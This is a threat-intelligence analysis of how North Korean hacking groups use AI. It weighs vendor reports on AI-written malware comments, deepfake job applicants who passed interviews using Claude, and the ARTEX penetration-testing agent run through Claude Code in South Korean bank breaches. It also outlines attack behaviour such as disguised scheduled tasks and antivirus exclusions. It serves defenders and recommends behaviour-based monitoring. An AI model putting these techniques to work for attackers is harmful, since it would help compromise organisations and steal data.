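AI plays almost no part in AhnLab's review of the year, released on 30 November 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lazarus and Kimsuky Behind 86 North Korean APT Attacks*, AhnLab counted 86 publicly disclosed activities by North Korean groups between October 2024 and September 2025, compared with 27 by Chinese groups and 18 each by Russian and Indian groups. Lazarus accounted for 31 of the North Korean activities and Kimsuky for 27. These figures include only what investigators chose to publish, so they overrepresent groups that many analysts watch.

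The methods in the review were mostly familiar. Kimsuky disguised malicious files as lecture requests and interview invitations. Lazarus broke into at least six South Korean organisations by exploiting flaws in widely used Korean software and infecting legitimate websites that its targets visited. The newspaper mentions AI only once, to say there were recent signs of Kimsuky using AI-generated fake IDs, like the military card of July 2025.

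S2W, a South Korean threat intelligence company, counted 99 North Korean hacking cases in the first half of 2026, up 13.8 percent from the previous six months. South Korea was the most frequent target, with 19 cases, followed by the United States with 8. Herald Economy's *북한, 한국 노린 해킹 늘었다…AI·딥페이크까지 악용* (2026) reports that the hackers actively used generative AI and deepfakes, along with fake job offers and open-source software. But they still relied mainly on deceiving people into running something, and the newspaper doesn't say how many cases involved AI. S2W and AhnLab evidently count cases differently, since S2W recorded 87 for the second half of 2025 alone, so S2W's total doesn't indicate a surge since AhnLab's count.

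The largest thefts also had explanations that did not involve AI. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. CrowdStrike, an American security company, attributes the theft to a group it calls Pressure Chollima. The hackers entered Bybit's systems with login credentials stolen from software developers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT and Gemini Gain Popularity in North Korea*, which summarises CrowdStrike's annual report of February 2026. The article describes another North Korean group's heavy use of AI but does not link AI to the Bybit theft.

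In November 2025, the South Korean exchange Upbit lost 44.5 billion won, about one-fiftieth as much. The Asia Business Daily reports a strong suspicion that Lazarus was responsible, because the theft resembled earlier ones, including in the irregularities when the exchange's wallet signed transactions and the quiet dispersal of the money along many routes. The attribution is not confirmed. The accounts of both thefts explain them without AI, though the thieves might have used an LLM without investigators noticing, perhaps to write a message that won a developer's trust.

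### Doing the same work faster

Microsoft has made the most detailed case for AI as a labour saver. Its *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, called AI a "force multiplier" that speeds up work such as drafting phishing messages, summarising stolen data and debugging malware. People still chose the objectives and targets. Its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October, described North Korean groups expanding their use of AI to varying degrees.

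Microsoft placed eight groups on a four-stage scale of AI use, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Three were at the top stage, where AI is part of the whole workflow. They included Jasper Sleet, which runs fake IT workers, and Jade Sleet, whose members pose as recruiters. Emerald Sleet, which overlaps with Kimsuky, ranked lowest of the eight, at the second stage. Most of the South Korean evidence concerns Kimsuky, so it may understate what North Korean hackers as a whole do with AI.

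The most concrete evidence in Microsoft's study was a collection of more than 100 PDF lures from August and September 2026, used in mass phishing against South Korean users. Their metadata showed that the attackers had made dozens at a time within minutes. These batches closely resemble the decoys that Genians found in August, but Genians attributes its documents to Kimsuky, while Microsoft attributes the PDFs to Onyx Sleet, its name for the group usually called Andariel. Two groups may have adopted the same method, or the companies may have seen parts of the same campaign and disagreed about who was behind it.

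Microsoft considers it highly likely that an AI platform produced the PDFs. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because a template and a script can be just as fast. Jade Sleet posed as recruiters from three fake companies within one week in June, and Microsoft took that pace and breadth as a sign of generative AI, but a larger team could also explain it.

Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026) describes a clearer trace of AI in malware from Konni, another North Korean group. The malware is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a computer. Its code had unusually tidy explanations and a comment marking one value as "your permanent project UUID". A UUID is a long identifying number, and the comment reads like a chatbot's note on what the user should fill in. The attackers filled in the number but left the note, much as Kimsuky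 later left the placeholders in its loan offers.

The rest of Konni's operation used older methods. It started with a shortcut file like those in the group's earlier attacks, and an earlier variant reused script names from 2024. Check Point Research concluded that the group was probably trying to speed up development while keeping delivery methods that worked. This supports the view that AI mainly saves labour, although the company did not measure how much time the AI saved.

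On 16 November 2026, Edaily's *北 해킹조직, 악성코드 제작에도 AI 활용…사이버 공격 고도화 우려* reported an analysis that North Korean hackers routinely use AI for everything from researching targets to making malware, and can therefore run sophisticated attacks with fewer people. Microsoft had published much the same conclusions 18 days earlier, so the story may not be independent evidence. The staffing claim is plausible, but testing it requires figures on the groups' staff numbers and output.

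### Making up for weaknesses

The best evidence that AI can make up for missing skills, rather than just save time, comes from North Korean IT workers who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI, yet used Claude to pass interviews and keep their jobs.

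CrowdStrike found something similar in a group it calls Famous Chollima, which used AI for résumés, false identities and deepfake interview videos. The Asia Business Daily reports that the group's activity doubled in 2025 and that it tried to get into more than 300 companies. AI may have contributed to this growth, but more recruits or more remote vacancies could also have caused it.

Each of the Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 seemed to have one job, such as converting a Chrome extension for Apple's Safari browser or setting up a private network on a Windows server. These tasks suggest that the operators could program but had gaps in their knowledge. An LLM can help one programmer fill such a gap without giving the group a new ability, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the operators capabilities beyond what was already publicly available.

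North Korean hackers who attack South Koreans are native speakers of Korean, so an LLM has less to correct than in English or Japanese, though northern words and spellings sometimes give them away. They also have older ways to get around a language barrier. Enki White Hat analysed a Kimsuky campaign against Japanese targets in which one phishing email contained only a short line in Japanese asking the recipient to look at some material. The decoy was a genuine column by a professor affiliated with a Japanese institute.

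How much AI adds therefore depends on who is using it. It can get an unqualified applicant through a job interview, but a group that can already break into a cryptocurrency exchange has fewer weaknesses for it to fix. Analysts often study different groups, which may also explain some of their disagreement.

### Towards automated attacks

Seoul Shinmun's *北, AI 에이전트로 ‘자동 해킹 공격’* (2026) reported on 8 September that Genians, the security company behind the opencode finding, believed AI had begun to automate hacking work itself. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that an AI agent had apparently produced decoy documents, which is a small part of the work. Genians did not report that an agent had chosen a target, broken into a computer or decided what to steal.

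Kim Myung-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, made a bolder forecast the same day, that attacks using AI agents by state-backed groups, including North Korea's, would become visible by the end of 2026. In 김 (2026), *북한 해커도 AI로 무장…"연말 AI 에이전트 공격 가시화"*, he added that much would depend on computing power, because a model must process enormous amounts of text to search for software flaws. He said North Korea could use freely downloadable models without anyone's help. Such models remove the need for training data, which analysts often cite as North Korea's weak point, but the hackers still need hardware or rented computers to run them on a large scale.

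Microsoft judged in October that humans still directed North Korean operations. But IntelFusions also relays Microsoft's finding that Onyx Sleet and another group, Pearl Sleet, had started using ARTEX late that month. ARTEX is an open-source AI system for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Attackers can use it on systems they have no permission to test. This fits Kim's forecast, although IntelFusions reports no successful break-in by either group using ARTEX.

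South Korea already knew of ARTEX from another case. On 30 September 2026, news emerged of a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators found traces of ARTEX, which can scan for weaknesses and work out a route of attack automatically.

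CrowdStrike reported on 7 October that the attacker had combined ARTEX with several AI models, including two Chinese ones, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The company did not identify the attacker but believed they spoke Chinese (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The next day, police were still examining whether an individual or an organised group was responsible (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026).

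Officials did not name North Korea in these early October accounts, or in connection with the breach at the state power company KEPCO, which surfaced around the same time. Park Jie-won, a former NIS director who now sits in parliament, wrote on 5 October that the NIS had detected the KEPCO breach and notified the company. He urged the government to use the agency's abilities against AI hacking, according to 배 (2026), in *박지원 “국정원에 AI해킹 대비 ‘○○○ 프로젝트’, 적극 활용해야”*. At a parliamentary hearing the next day, legislators pressed the science minister about missing funds for a new KISA centre that handles software flaws. 안 and 서 (2026), in *AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼*, do not report any discussion of who was to blame.

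Two North Korean groups use ARTEX, but that is not enough to link North Korea to the bank breaches, because anyone can obtain the tool and Microsoft dates the North Korean use to several weeks after the breaches. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now allows people without specialised skills to hack easily. If so, AI may reduce North Korea's lead over less experienced attackers. It could also make attribution harder, since a sophisticated break-in would be weaker evidence of a state group.

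### The intelligence service's position

The NIS set up a National AI Security Centre in February 2025. In September 2026 it announced plans to extend its safety evaluations from LLMs to AI agents. It will also build a database of threats, including cyber threats, with the AI Safety Institute to help counter hacking that misuses AI. 방 (2026) describes these measures in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*. They address AI-enabled hacking in general.

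On 29 October, the NIS told legislators that North Korea had created an organisation to oversee the development of AI for defence, according to Yoo Young-ha, a member of parliament's intelligence committee, who spoke to reporters after a closed audit of the agency. *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"* (송, 2026) does not give the organisation's name, size or projects. Defence AI could mean drones, target recognition or systems that help commanders make decisions. The briefing is evidence that North Korea takes military AI seriously, but it does not show that its hackers have received better tools.

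In January 2024, the agency's position was that North Korea had not used generative AI in actual cyberwarfare. Neither account updates that position, although the forged military ID and the opencode decoys have since made it outdated. The agency may well know more than it has disclosed.

### How far outside findings support the Korean ones

Like Genians, Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI, so all five companies have a commercial interest. NIS information often comes from an unnamed official or through a legislator, who may leave out qualifications or stress whatever suits a political argument.

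Analysts are also more likely to detect careless users, such as those who left behind the ChatGPT label, the name opencode and the comment in Konni's code. Hackers who clean their files leave much less to find. Most failed experiments also disappear, so outsiders cannot tell how often AI gave the hackers broken code or a useless plan. Analysts can also overestimate AI use when they mistake a person's neat comments for the work of an LLM.

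Genians can best answer doubts about its commercial interest by pointing to the file fingerprints it publishes, which others can check. Check Point Research and Enki White Hat also publish them. Published fingerprints make an attack hard to invent, but they cannot prove who wrote a file or whether AI helped. Similar results from organisations with different kinds of access are better evidence on those questions.

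OpenAI's account records are the most useful comparison because they show what people asked for. The operators of the banned accounts asked about retrieving files from GitHub, as Kimsuky does in its GitPower campaign. They also worked on fake human-verification pages like the one used in the June 2025 attack, in which Genians had found no AI-made content. The resemblance shows how AI could have contributed to that attack without leaving a trace in the files, though it does not prove that ChatGPT was used.

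OpenAI could not attribute the accounts on its own and relied partly on their overlap with activity that another company, Trellix, had linked to spear phishing against diplomatic missions in South Korea. It also found no evidence that its models had generated the malware Trellix described. The outside findings make it more credible that North Korean hackers use AI for code and phishing, but they do not confirm what Genians saw in its server logs.

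### Why Genians recommends watching behaviour

Three attacks that Genians, Check Point Research and Enki White Hat analysed show why Genians advises watching what programs do. Each involved something that AI had made or probably made, but at a different stage.

| | Kimsuky, July 2025 | Konni, reported January 2026 | Kimsuky, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the victim opened | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
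| Part attributed to AI | Picture of an ID card | Backdoor | Browser extension that steals email |
| Disguise of the recurring task | Hancom Office update | OneDrive startup task | Chrome update |
| How often the task ran | Every 7 minutes | Every hour | Every 15 minutes |

People who look for clumsy language or a badly made card will miss more attacks as LLMs improve. The attack's behavior on the computer is harder to disguise. A file that looks like a document starts a command tool, contacts an unfamiliar server and schedules a hidden task under the name of a well-known product. An ordinary document does not do this, so EDR software can flag the combination even if the decoy's text is perfect and no antivirus company has seen the file before.

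The method has weaknesses. Kimsuky also installed legitimate remote-control programs such as AnyDesk, which many companies use, and Konni's backdoor set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the folder where the backdoor was hidden. A security team therefore needs to know which programs and connections are normal on its own network. In September, Yang Jong-heon of S2W recommended a broader approach that combines intelligence about early signs of an attack, which his company sells, with monitoring to catch the start of an attack and commercial protection against phishing. He argued that keeping attackers from getting their tools was already difficult before AI.

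Monitoring employees' computers is also of little help against a fake IT worker, who may do an ordinary job with access the employer has granted. Microsoft advises employers to screen for such workers during hiring by contacting references by phone or video, checking whether a candidate's phone number or social media profiles also belong to other accounts, and being suspicious of anyone who cannot appear on camera across several interviews.
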